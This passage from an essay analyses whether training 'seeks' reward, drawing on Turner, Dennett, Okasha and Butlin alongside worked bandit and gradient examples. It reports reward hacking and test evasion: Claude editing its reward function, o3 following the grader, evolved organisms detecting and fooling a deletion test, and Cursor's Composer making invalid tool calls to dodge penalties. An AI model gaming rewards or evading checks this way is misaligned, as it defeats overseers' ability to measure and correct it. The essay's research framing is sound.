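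The proofs depend on how slowly the policy abandons an arm. If a run kept drawing A, the chance of drawing B at draw number *t* would shrink only about as fast as 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to draw B again eventually. If the chance shrank as fast as 1/*t*², the sum would stay finite and some runs would never return to B. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) calls the speed of this shrinkage an algorithm's committal rate, and shows that some other update rules commit permanently to a worse arm in some runs.

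Someone who thinks that training optimizes reward can take the expected update and the convergence proofs as strong evidence, and treat the step towards A as noise, like a misleading batch of examples in ordinary gradient descent. Someone who thinks that training only reinforces can answer that B's reward of 10 had no effect on the policy until the policy sampled B. The proofs allow unlimited time, but real runs stop. A bandit also has few arms, while a language model can produce so many texts that it will never try most of them.

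The example supports both claims, since one is about the average over possible draws and the other is about the effect of a single draw. Engineers can bring the effect of a single draw closer to the average effect by subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the usual reward. With a baseline of 5.5, A's reward of 1 becomes −4.5 and B's reward of 10 becomes +4.5. Drawing either arm now changes A's logit by −0.225 and B's by +0.225, so even a draw of A makes B more likely. But a program would normally have to estimate the 5.5 from earlier draws of both arms, and it still can't respond to a reward that hasn't been observed or given to it as input.

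### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the view that a trained policy tries to maximize reward. Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement-learning theory, says he once held that view. He argues that it is better to think of reward as a schedule of reinforcement, which shapes the computations inside a network, than as a measure of how good an outcome is, as textbooks commonly do.

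Turner gives the example of a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens the computations for recognising trash and picking it up. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. A robot that later discovered what the button does could foresee that pressing it would lead to more button-pressing in future, but nothing in the robot's training so far would have given it a reason to want that.

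Turner doesn't think convergence proofs undermine this view. He argues that if they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a drug that gave them a large reward. The proofs don't apply because they require a learner to keep exploring, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This is a good reason not to expect a trained policy to find every source of reward, but a weaker reason to deny that training raises reward, because updates can still shift the policy toward the more rewarding actions among those it tries.

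Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he changed this to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain situations, because the original claim isn't true in general. In September 2023 he added that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of its surroundings. He also concluded in the 2022 text that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but a later version says only that reward doesn't automatically describe what the trained AI values.

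In a more recent essay, Turner separates three claims: that reward is not by definition the optimization target, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily optimize the reward signal. Only the third is a prediction about trained models, and he says the other two would hold even if it turned out to be wrong.

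The first claim is right, because the update formula doesn't specify what the resulting policy will value. The second is less certain. Turner's best example is reward shaping, in which developers reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves. But a reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one does seem to roughly represent what the developers want.

In defence of his forecast, Turner distinguishes optimizing the reward signal from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he concedes that reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. He reasoned then that a system wouldn't know about reward early in reinforcement learning, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it,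 but language models have already read about reward by that stage. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously.

Højmark and colleagues expect the opposite, because a model trained on many different tasks can do well under almost any reward function by working out what the grader wants. They expect training on outcomes to push models toward doing this. Turner's original essay allowed that a broad range of tasks could have this effect. The sharp growth in grader-following that Højmark and colleagues measured during o3's training counts against Turner's forecast but falls short of the test he set for it. To meet that test, a system must try to influence the reward signal itself and reliably choose reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

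### The reply that the set-up seeks reward

An early commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* agreed that policies trained by reinforcement learning probably don't purely optimize anything, but added that researchers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. Another reader made a similar suggestion about a disagreement between Turner and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Perhaps Bengio meant that reward is the target of training, while Turner meant that it isn't the target of the trained policy. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about trained policies.

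Whatever Bengio meant, the distinction is a good one, and Turner's main argument doesn't conflict with it. The derivation of REINFORCE starts from expected reward, and people use the rule because it tends to raise expected reward. If someone swapped the two rewards in the bandit, the same program would converge to A. Reward therefore has the causal role that Sober's definition requires, and the run literally selects for high reward. Whether the run also *seeks* reward is a separate question, because selection for a trait can happen without anything that represents a goal. The line between training and policy is less clear when a trained network runs its own learning procedure, but that doesn't affect the bandit, whose policy is only a pair of logits.

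### Predicting motivations from selection

The selection view can also be used to predict a model's motivations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats possible motivations as competing during training. A motivation gains influence over the model's behaviour to the extent that it leads to actions that training strengthens. The prediction therefore depends on what each candidate motivation would make the model do during training, and how those actions would be rewarded.

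Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. It might care about passing the tests, want to be deployed for the sake of some later aim, or have good programming habits. If all three lead to the same programs, a forecaster has to consider which motivation was most likely to arise. But if one test is faulty and passes only incorrect programs, a model that cares about passing tests can write an incorrect program to pass it, while a model with good habits loses the reward. If this happened often enough, training would favour the first motivation over the third. The forecaster can predict this from facts about the tests and the model, without assuming that the training process wants anything.

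*Alignment by Socialization* reduces the process further, to a "reward frequency" that records how often each action earns a reward in each situation. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the model completed its task, completing the task has a reward frequency of 1. The same mathematics applies when a customer gives the next job to whichever instance finished the last one, or when a platform cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. The reward frequency reflects these judgements but does not record who made them or by what criteria, so it can help predict what selection will favour without identifying whose purposes guide it.

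## The view that training can be described as if it had goals

Biologists who are sure that honeybees have no desires still write that workers eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has long defended such talk, arguing that people may treat anything as having beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, someone who says that a training run "seeks" a low loss needs only to show that this description predicts the run's behaviour well.

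### Three ways of predicting a machine

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as an agent. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes Dennett's account of how the intentional stance works: one decides to treat the object as rational, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

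Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Its program determines every move, but no human opponent could follow all the steps. An opponent who assumes that the machine wants to win and that it notices threats can still predict that it will move an endangered queen.

Dennett counts working through a program's instructions as part of the design stance. For the earlier loss (θ − 3)² with a step size of 0.1, the design and intentional stances both predict that θ will approach 3. With a step size of 1.1, the design stance correctly predicts that the loss will rise at every step, while the intentional stance predicts smaller steps, because an agent that wanted a low loss would notice the rise and adjust. The physical stance is needed only if something like a memory chip fails.

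Dennett goes further than calling this a convenient fiction. As Veit explains, he thinks the preferences of a thermostat and those of an adult human differ only in complexity. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real from as-if beliefs and desires. But Okasha points out that some cases are still clearly real and others clearly as-if.

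### Reasons that nobody has in mind

Dennett also writes of "Mother Nature" and her reasons. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its foster parents' nest. The reason is that the chick will get more food, but the chick doesn't know this, and natural selection has no mind to know it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why a trait spread, although nobody represented the reason until a biologist worked it out.

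Training can produce the same kind of reason. Suppose the drawer-opening robot comes to slow its hand just before touching the handle, because a fast hand bounces off. The engineers may never have thought of this. The reward depends only on the drawer, and the robot's network may contain nothing that represents bouncing. Training strengthened the slowing because it helped the robot earn rewards. One can accept that such reasons exist without supposing that the training process was aware of them.

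### The organism as agent and Mother Nature as agent

Okasha argues that speaking of goals adds something to biologists' talk of functions, because functions belong to single traits while goals belong to whole organisms. Calling an organism an agent therefore presupposes what he calls unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness.

Sometimes this unity partly breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which lets the parasite complete its life cycle. Asking what the fly or the ant is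 trying to achieve would mislead a biologist here, although each animal's other behaviour mostly fits the usual answer.

In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that people too have conflicting aims. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility. Okasha treats sterility as the genes' goal, but Wilson asks why one shouldn't say that the plant "tolerates" being sterile. The objection also exposes a weakness in the intentional stance. If a speaker can always add another attitude to save the description, the description no longer rules anything out or predicts anything.

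In his book, Okasha separates two kinds of agential thinking. Type 1 treats a product of evolution, such as an organism, as an agent, while type 2 treats natural selection itself as one. He thinks biologists should drop type 2 because, as Veit reports, it encourages the mistaken idea that selection is a directed process that leads to ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, but notes that Hannah Rubin, a philosopher who works on evolutionary game theory, has defended it.

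"Gradient descent wants a low loss" is what Okasha calls type 2 thinking, because it attributes a goal to the training process rather than the trained model. His objection that natural selection has no direction doesn't apply to a training run with a written loss, which does have one, but his warning against expecting perfect results still holds.

Unity of purpose is also easier to find in training than in a fly. An ordinary training run adjusts every parameter to reduce the same loss, so no parameter can gain at the expense of the rest the way the fly's X chromosome does. Adversarial training is an exception because two networks learn from opposed losses. The sequence of stages that produces a language model can also lack this unity. For example, preference fine-tuning may make an agreeable wrong answer more likely, and a later stage that uses a program to check answers may make it less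 likely.

### Whether agent talk misleads

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He grants that it helps in some contexts, but says that people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop, even when they mean it only as a metaphor. In his view, they then look for a plot behind every outcome and lose interest in plain causes.

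Psychology gives some support to this worry. Veit cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger shape. The viewers attributed intentions and goals to the moving shapes. If people see agents even in triangles, then the fact that they easily see one in a falling loss curve is not evidence that training is well described as an agent.

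Dennett replied in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book. He observed that agent talk occurs throughout evolutionary biology, including in Godfrey-Smith's explanations. He said he had expected Godfrey-Smith's book to give many examples of such talk leading biologists into fruitless research, but found none.

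Veit tries to supply some. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can make a glue that holds its cells together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where they get oxygen. Mutants that benefit from the mat without making glue soon multiply until the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants "cheats", which made them look like a problem for the group to solve. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested instead that the cheats could leave the collapsing mat and start new ones, much as reproductive cells do. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle used cheats had higher fitness than groups that purged them. The biologist Corina Tarnita concludes that "producers" and "non-producers" would be better terms.

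The case answers Dennett's challenge only in part. Veit admits that the mistake may have been casting these particular cells as cheats, and not the broader practice of thinking in terms of agents. But the case does show that a loaded word can make a good hypothesis look unattractive.

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) is less worried, and compares agents to other useful fictions in science. Biologists who study population cycles in rabbits find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, although a real population is always a whole number. This is a fair defence of using a fiction, but biologists can check the result against a count of rabbits, and the claim that a training run seeks a low loss needs a similar check.

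### Fodor's objection

If Jerry Fodor's objection is correct, natural selection doesn't have even free-floating reasons. Polar bears are white and match their surroundings. In the Arctic these two traits always go together, so the same bears survive whichever trait selection is "for". A breeder could select for only one trait by having it in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concluded that nothing could make it true that bears were selected for camouflage rather than whiteness.

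The usual reply is to ask what would happen if white bears no longer matched their background. On brown ground, they would lose their advantage and brown bears would gain it. Matching the background therefore caused the bears' success, and whiteness helped only because the background was snow. Fodor anticipated this reply and argued that the bears never lived on brown ground, and that a mindless process can't respond to something that didn't happen.

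That is true, but the reply doesn't require the process to respond to it. A key opens a lock because of its shape and not its colour, even if every key of that shape happens to be brass. Whether a steel key of that shape would also open the lock depends on how the lock works, and the question has a definite answer even if the lock doesn't represent steel keys. Selection *for* a trait, in the causal sense, requires only this kind of dependence.

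In machine learning, an engineer can run the comparison that Fodor thought unavailable. In the mazes where every door is red, the engineer can repaint the doors blue and run the reward function again. If the code checks only whether the policy has reached a door, the reward will be the same. This test shows what the reward depends on, but not whether the trained policy heads for doors or for red things. Engineers can therefore answer Fodor's objection to claims about what training selects for, but they can't infer the policy's goal from those claims.

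### Where the description predicts well

The chemist Leslie Orgel's second rule is that evolution is cleverer than you are. A biologist who finds a seemingly pointless or clumsy trait should suspect that it has an undiscovered use before calling it a defect. This treats evolution as an agent, and it has often been good advice.

Experiments with simulated evolution allow a closer check, because researchers know exactly what they scored. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects reports from such experiments. Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to evolve ways of walking. Some instead became tall, rigid towers that reached a high speed by falling over. In another case, an evolutionary program had to repair faulty sorting software. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the evolved version passed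 by always returning an empty list.

Charles Ofria reported trying to prevent his digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he made the two environments look alike, they evolved to use random numbers to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. A mutant could then pass the test by luck and replicate quickly afterwards.

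Someone who imagined a clever opponent would have been less surprised by all three results than someone who imagined a loyal assistant. But Lehman and colleagues collected these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often Orgel's rule holds and how often simulated evolution misses a loophole that a clever opponent would have found. One can also use the rule to predict only that evolution will find some unexpected way to score well, not a specific one such as falling towers.

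### Where it predicts badly

Evolving populations often stay in a poor position when a much better one is available, which a clever agent wouldn't do. Dennett himself, following Godfrey-Smith, describes two ways this can happen. If no series of small improvements leads to the best position, a population gets stuck in a worse one. If reproductive success depends little on what the organisms are like, the population changes by chance, which biologists call drift.

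Gradient descent can also get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. The loss (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 0.31 has two valleys. From θ = 0.5, small steps lead to about 0.96, where the loss is 0.60. The loss is below 0.01 near −1.04, but reaching that valley would require going uphill first. The update rule correctly predicts that training ends near 0.96, whereas someone who imagines a seeker of low loss with the whole function available to it would expect it to end near −1.04.

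Training on a two-armed bandit is roughly analogous to drift. The direction of the first step is random, so someone who assumes that training seeks reward will predict the wrong direction half the time.

### "SGD prefers simple solutions"

Researchers often say that stochastic gradient descent prefers simple solutions. They use this to explain why a network with enough parameters to memorize its training data still does well on new data. They call this implicit regularization because the loss contains no term for simplicity. The word "prefers" also attributes a goal to the algorithm, and this description can be compared with the update rule in a small example.

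Suppose a model has parameters *a* and *b*, and the loss is (*a* + 2*b* − 5)². Infinitely many pairs bring the loss to zero. "Simple" might mean the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 2), or a pair that uses only one parameter, such as (0, 2.5). The gradient is always parallel to (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the parameters along a line in that direction from their starting point. A programmer can change this by storing *a* and *b* as the squares of two other numbers and training those instead. The number squared to give *b* then grows faster than the one squared to give *a*.

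| Set-up, with small steps | Final (*a*, *b*) | Smallest sum of squares? | Only one parameter in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (0, 0) | (1, 2) | Yes | No |
| Start at (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | No | No |
| Store *a* and *b* as squares, starting both stored numbers at 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | No | Very nearly |

The update rule predicts all three results. The claim that "gradient descent prefers simple solutions" predicts the first under one meaning of "simple" and the third under another, but neither meaning predicts the second. The apparent preference comes from the update rule, the starting point, and the way the model stores its parameters.

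Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a large network, but Scherlis and Belrose tested a related prediction in a 2025 study. They estimated how much of parameter space behaves like a given trained network, and compared networks that generalized well with overfitted ones that did badly on new data. The overfitted networks occupied smaller regions, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more complex behaviour.

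This fits the slogan, but Scherlis and Belrose favour an explanation that doesn't involve a preference. Under their "volume hypothesis", a network's architecture makes simple functions take up more of parameter space, and the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's size. The 2020 paper *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* had already found that SGD arrives at particular functions about as often as one would expect from drawing random parameters and keeping those that fit the data. If so, even Guess & Check would show much the same "preference".

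The volume hypothesis also implies that an engineer who wants a different kind of solution should look first at the architecture, which the slogan leaves out. The evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and measured volume is only one way to define simplicity. By this measure, a language model becomes more complex as it trains, because its region shrinks. A defender of the slogan therefore has to say that SGD prefers the simplest solution *that fits the data*, which is a reasonable but weaker claim.

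### What the stance adds when the code is known

Okasha describes a spider, *Portia*, that takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of the prey. It seems to scan the ground and plan a route, but experiments showed that it follows a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in its field of vision. Once biologists know this, explaining the spider's behavior by beliefs and plans makes it harder to understand.

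Describing a system as if it had goals can be useful even when its rule is known, if nobody can work out the rule's consequences in time. The update rule of gradient descent is better known than the spider's rule, and a chess computer's code may be just as well known, yet the computer's opponent still does better by assuming that it wants to win. For a network with billions of parameters, nobody can work out the consequences of the update rule without running the training.

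But Dennett's recipe requires beliefs as well as desires, and training can be credited with fewer beliefs than the chess computer. A chess program evaluates positions several moves ahead, so "it has seen the threat" corresponds to something in the machine. Plain gradient descent has only the slope at its current parameters. An agent that wanted a low loss and knew only that slope would step downhill, which is what the update rule already specifies. Crediting the run with more knowledge, such as the location of a lower minimum or the existence of a faulty test, starts to produce wrong predictions.

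Describing training as an agent can still help engineers find mistakes. Veit holds that in biology the empirical work comes first and the agent description later, but an engineer can also use the description to decide what to examine. Asking how a clever cheat would earn the reward for an open drawer may reveal a faulty sensor that nobody would notice by reading the update rule. The engineer then has to check whether the robot is ever likely to trigger the sensor during training, which depends on how the robot already moves, not on what a clever cheat would want.

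## The view that the learner, policy and update rule together, is the agent

Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "agent" for something wider than the update rule or the trained policy alone. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the agent as "the learner and decision maker" and everything outside it as the environment. A policy is only the agent's current way of choosing actions, which the learning method changes with experience. On this usage, one can hold that the update rule and policy together pursue reward even if neither gradient descent in general nor a finished policy does. The combined system acts, receives a reward and acts differently afterwards, which makes it more like something pursuing a goal than a passive filter.

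The textbook doesn't argue for this, however. Its "reward hypothesis" is a proposal for expressing goals mathematically, as the maximization of expected total reward. A footnote explains that the book uses "agent" instead of the engineers' term "controller" because more readers will understand it. The agent's boundary is also partly a choice. A robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward, even if that happens inside the robot, because the agent can't change it at will. Showing that whatever falls inside this boundary has a goal would take a separate argument.

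### Butlin's argument

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals, while supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct output for each input, does not.

He starts from the premise that an agent's activity can go well or badly by a non-arbitrary standard. A glacier moves, but it can't move incorrectly. A heart can pump badly, because natural selection gave it a function, but a heart isn't an agent, so agency must require more than a function.

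Butlin then adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's condition that an action is an output a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings. A bird that pecks at red pellets because they have tasted good meets this condition. A thermostat doesn't, because it was designed to turn on the heating in the cold and didn't learn to. But AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets the condition, since it learned in training to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet plainly pursues no goal, and concludes that Dretske's condition is too weak. This step depends on an intuition, but few people would dispute it.

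On his account, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to where its outputs lead. In training, its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner's output, by contrast, helps determine both its reward and its next situation, so doing well over a whole episode may require an action that brings no immediate reward.

Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot can illustrate this. The robot's battery is either high or low, and each can it finds earns a reward of 1, while recharging earns 0. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it changes the estimate by a fraction of the error

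R + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where R is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program applies half of each error. The robot searches with a high battery, finds two cans and still has a high battery, so Q(high, search) rises to 1. Later it recharges from low. The reward is 0, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and Q(low, recharge) rises to 0.45. Recharging has become more attractive although it has never earned anything itself.

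Butlin counts something as an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must produce some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

His last premise connects this to goals. When learning preserves a feature because of its effects, the feature acquires a function, as the heart did through natural selection. When learning also responds to the results of sequences of outputs, the whole system acquires a goal, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment across an episode.

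Under these conditions, a program that plans with a map supplied by its programmers isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. Programs that solve bandit problems generally aren't agents either, because pulling an arm doesn't change the situation the program faces next. Nor is a language model trained only to predict the next word, because its predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next. A language model also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could qualify.

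The weakest step in Butlin's argument is the inference from sensitivity to having a goal. He accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient. This method averages the total reward that followed each action, then favours the actions with the best averages. Someone who thinks that training only reinforces can accept this description and call the process reinforcement over a longer period. Butlin would have to reply that "goal" here means a standard for judging a system's outputs. He says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that a reinforcement learner represents an outcome and steers towards it.

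### A spam filter retrained every day

Butlin lists spam filters among the systems that don't seem to be agents. A filter that trains every night on the day's labelled mail is a harder case than AlexNet, because spammers reword the messages it blocks, so its outputs do affect its later inputs.

Suppose that if a spam filter blocks a certain message, the sender tries ten new versions the next day and three get through, but if the filter lets the message pass, the sender sends nothing more. Over two days, the user receives three unwanted messages if the filter blocks the first one, and one if it doesn't. The nightly training still pushes the filter towards blocking, because the correct label is "spam" whatever happens afterwards. A reinforcement learner penalized by 1 for each spam message that reached the inbox over a week could learn to let the message pass.

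The filter therefore keeps learning and influences its own future, but it fails Butlin's second condition because its training treats each message separately. Butlin makes a similar point when he writes that AlexNet still wouldn't be an agent if its outputs affected later images.

Butlin's contrast holds in this case, but it is between ways of assigning credit. If engineers labelled each message according to how much spam followed the filter's decision, a supervised update would also be sensitive to consequences, and the contrast would no longer neatly separate the two branches of machine learning.

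### The devaluation test

Psychologists can test for the stronger kind of goal that Butlin sets aside. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then separately pair the pellets with a drug that makes the rat ill, and finally let it press the lever again without delivering any pellets.

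If the rat presses less, it has apparently combined its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now unpleasant, and psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, although it would refuse a pellet, they call the pressing a habit. Experimenters must withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing now leads to something bad. They can also lower a food's value by letting the animal eat its fill of it beforehand. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just been fed.

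The result depends on the training as well as the animal. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. When only about half the tones brought a pellet, the pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the pressing became a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

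Habits can still change with experience. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats given amphetamine before training kept pressing a lever when it delivered no food, even though the food had become less valuable to them. They pressed less once the lever delivered the food again. Rats also given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not lost value.

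Machines can take a version of the same test, with a change in reward standing in for the spoiled pellets.

| System | Before new experience | After new experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit learner without a model | No change | Gradual change |
| Learner that plans with a stored reward table | Change as soon as the table does | Further change |
| Frozen policy with no information about reward | No change | No change |
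| Training run with an edited reward function | No change in the policy | Change, if the new rewards produce updates |

In the two-armed bandit, arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 10. If B's reward falls to 0 after the policy has learned to choose B 99% of the time, the next choice is still B with probability 0.99. The learner can unlearn this preference, but only slowly, as a rat unlearns a habit. The policy-gradient update is multiplied by the reward, so drawing B and receiving 0 changes nothing. Only the rare draws of A change the policy, and with a step size of 0.1 it takes nearly 600 draws in total, on average, before A is as likely as B.

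Other learners do better, such as R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes. It stores estimates of what each action leads to and what reward each state brings, and chooses actions by looking several steps ahead. If its reward estimate for a state falls, its next plan can avoid that state, even if it has never tried the new route. R-Max passes because it models consequences, and it would still pass with the rest of its learning switched off. This fits the definition in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which makes the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions the essential property of an agent. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* questions whether the distinction between learners with and without models is relevant to the brain, but anyone can check whether a program stores a model.

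Editing the reward function during training is the most direct test of the view that the learner pursues reward. Suppose a robot has learned to open drawers, and engineers then swap the rewards so that opening the drawer earns 0 and leaving it closed earns 1. On its next attempt, the robot still opens the drawer. If it opens the drawer every time, every attempt earns 0 and the basic policy-gradient rule never changes the policy. Training can reverse the behavior only if the robot occasionally fails to open the drawer and earns a 1.

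An agent that wanted reward, whatever earned it, would switch to closed drawers as soon as it had information about the edit, while an agent that wanted open drawers would treat the edit as an obstacle. The new reward function is in the computer's memory, but the run does neither because the update rule uses only the rewards of actions the policy has tried.

A trained model may do better on this test than the process that trained it. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, training a late o3 checkpoint on documents about what the grader rewards sharply changed how often it broke its promise, without any new reward for the coding task. This suggests that sensitivity to the value of an outcome can lie in what a policy has learned and doesn't have to come from the update rule. The experiment isn't quite a devaluation test, though, because training on the documents changed the weights.

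### When the learning stops

If the agent is the whole learner, it usually no longer exists by the time anyone uses the result, because developers commonly stop updating a model's weights before they release it. A drawer-opening robot in somebody's kitchen then has a policy but no update rule, so on the strict version of this view it is only the product of an agent. The claim that the system wants reward might therefore be true of the training run but false of the robot.

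Butlin defines agents by how their outputs came about, and rejects defining them by their capacity to go on learning. On his account, a frozen system remains an agent because its outputs still result from a history of learning that was sensitive to consequences. By the same reasoning, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. His account therefore supports the claim that this kind of learning produces agents, but not the claim that the update rule must remain part of them.

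Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a second robot's network to copy the first robot's policy exactly. The two robots will move identically in every kitchen, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent. He accepts this drawback of relying on history, and argues that an account based only on a system's present reasoning would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing reinforcement learner, since neither reasons much when it produces an output.

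That may be a good reason to judge the two robots by different standards, but it doesn't help predict what they will do. If someone stopped wanting open drawers, both robots would keep opening them. Whether a system adjusts its means when circumstances change depends more on its present capacities than on its origins, and the frozen robot has lost the capacity that made the learner look like an agent.

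### Models that go on learning in use

Some developers keep training a model on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming-software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Daily Dose of Data Science, a machine-learning tutorial site, dates the description to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

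In a live comparison, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting code. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step.

Composer also learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The training system originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to run a command. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" this trick, but the update rule could produce it without foresight. Penalties make genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, and if invalid calls are never penalised, they can gradually become more likely.

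The new tactic developed through repeated acting and updating, which is fairly good evidence for treating the learner as a unit. But each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so when Cursor began to count broken calls as negative examples, only versions trained under the new rule could respond to it, much as a habit changes after new experience.

In another case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. The learner could not recognise this as a fault, because the questions were successful under its reward function. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and rewrote the reward function.

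## The view that the goals belong to developers and their training loop as a whole

When Cursor's model began asking questions instead of editing code, the update rule kept running unchanged, and Cursor's engineers had to notice the problem and rewrite the reward function. On the fifth view, this is typical, because an update rule is a tool, like a drill, and goals come only from the people who write the loss, inspect the results, change the data and restart the run.

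The small examples from earlier fit this view. When gradient descent settles in the worse of two valleys, an engineer can restart it from θ = −0.5, and the same rule will reach the better one. When a step size of 1.1 makes the loss climb, the engineer can try 0.1. Pursuing a goal requires changing the means when they fail, and in both cases the engineer makes that change.

### Researchers who want reward

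Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy. Even if he is right, reward may still be the target of capabilities researchers, the people who try to make AI systems more capable. They devise a training method, measure how much reward the policies it produces earn, and keep or change the method based on the result.

Including developers in the process matters for forecasting whether training will produce a network that runs a search of its own. Such networks may occupy so small a region of parameter space that gradient descent would never find one in a single run with a fixed architecture. But researchers who expect such a network to be more capable can keep changing the architecture, the data and the settings until gradient descent finds one.

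Still, "researchers want reward" is only roughly true. If they wanted only a high score in one Atari game, they could often write a program for that game by hand. They want a method that works on many tasks, and they use the score to measure progress. When a score stops measuring what they care about, they can replace it, which the update rule can't do.

### A causal test for agents

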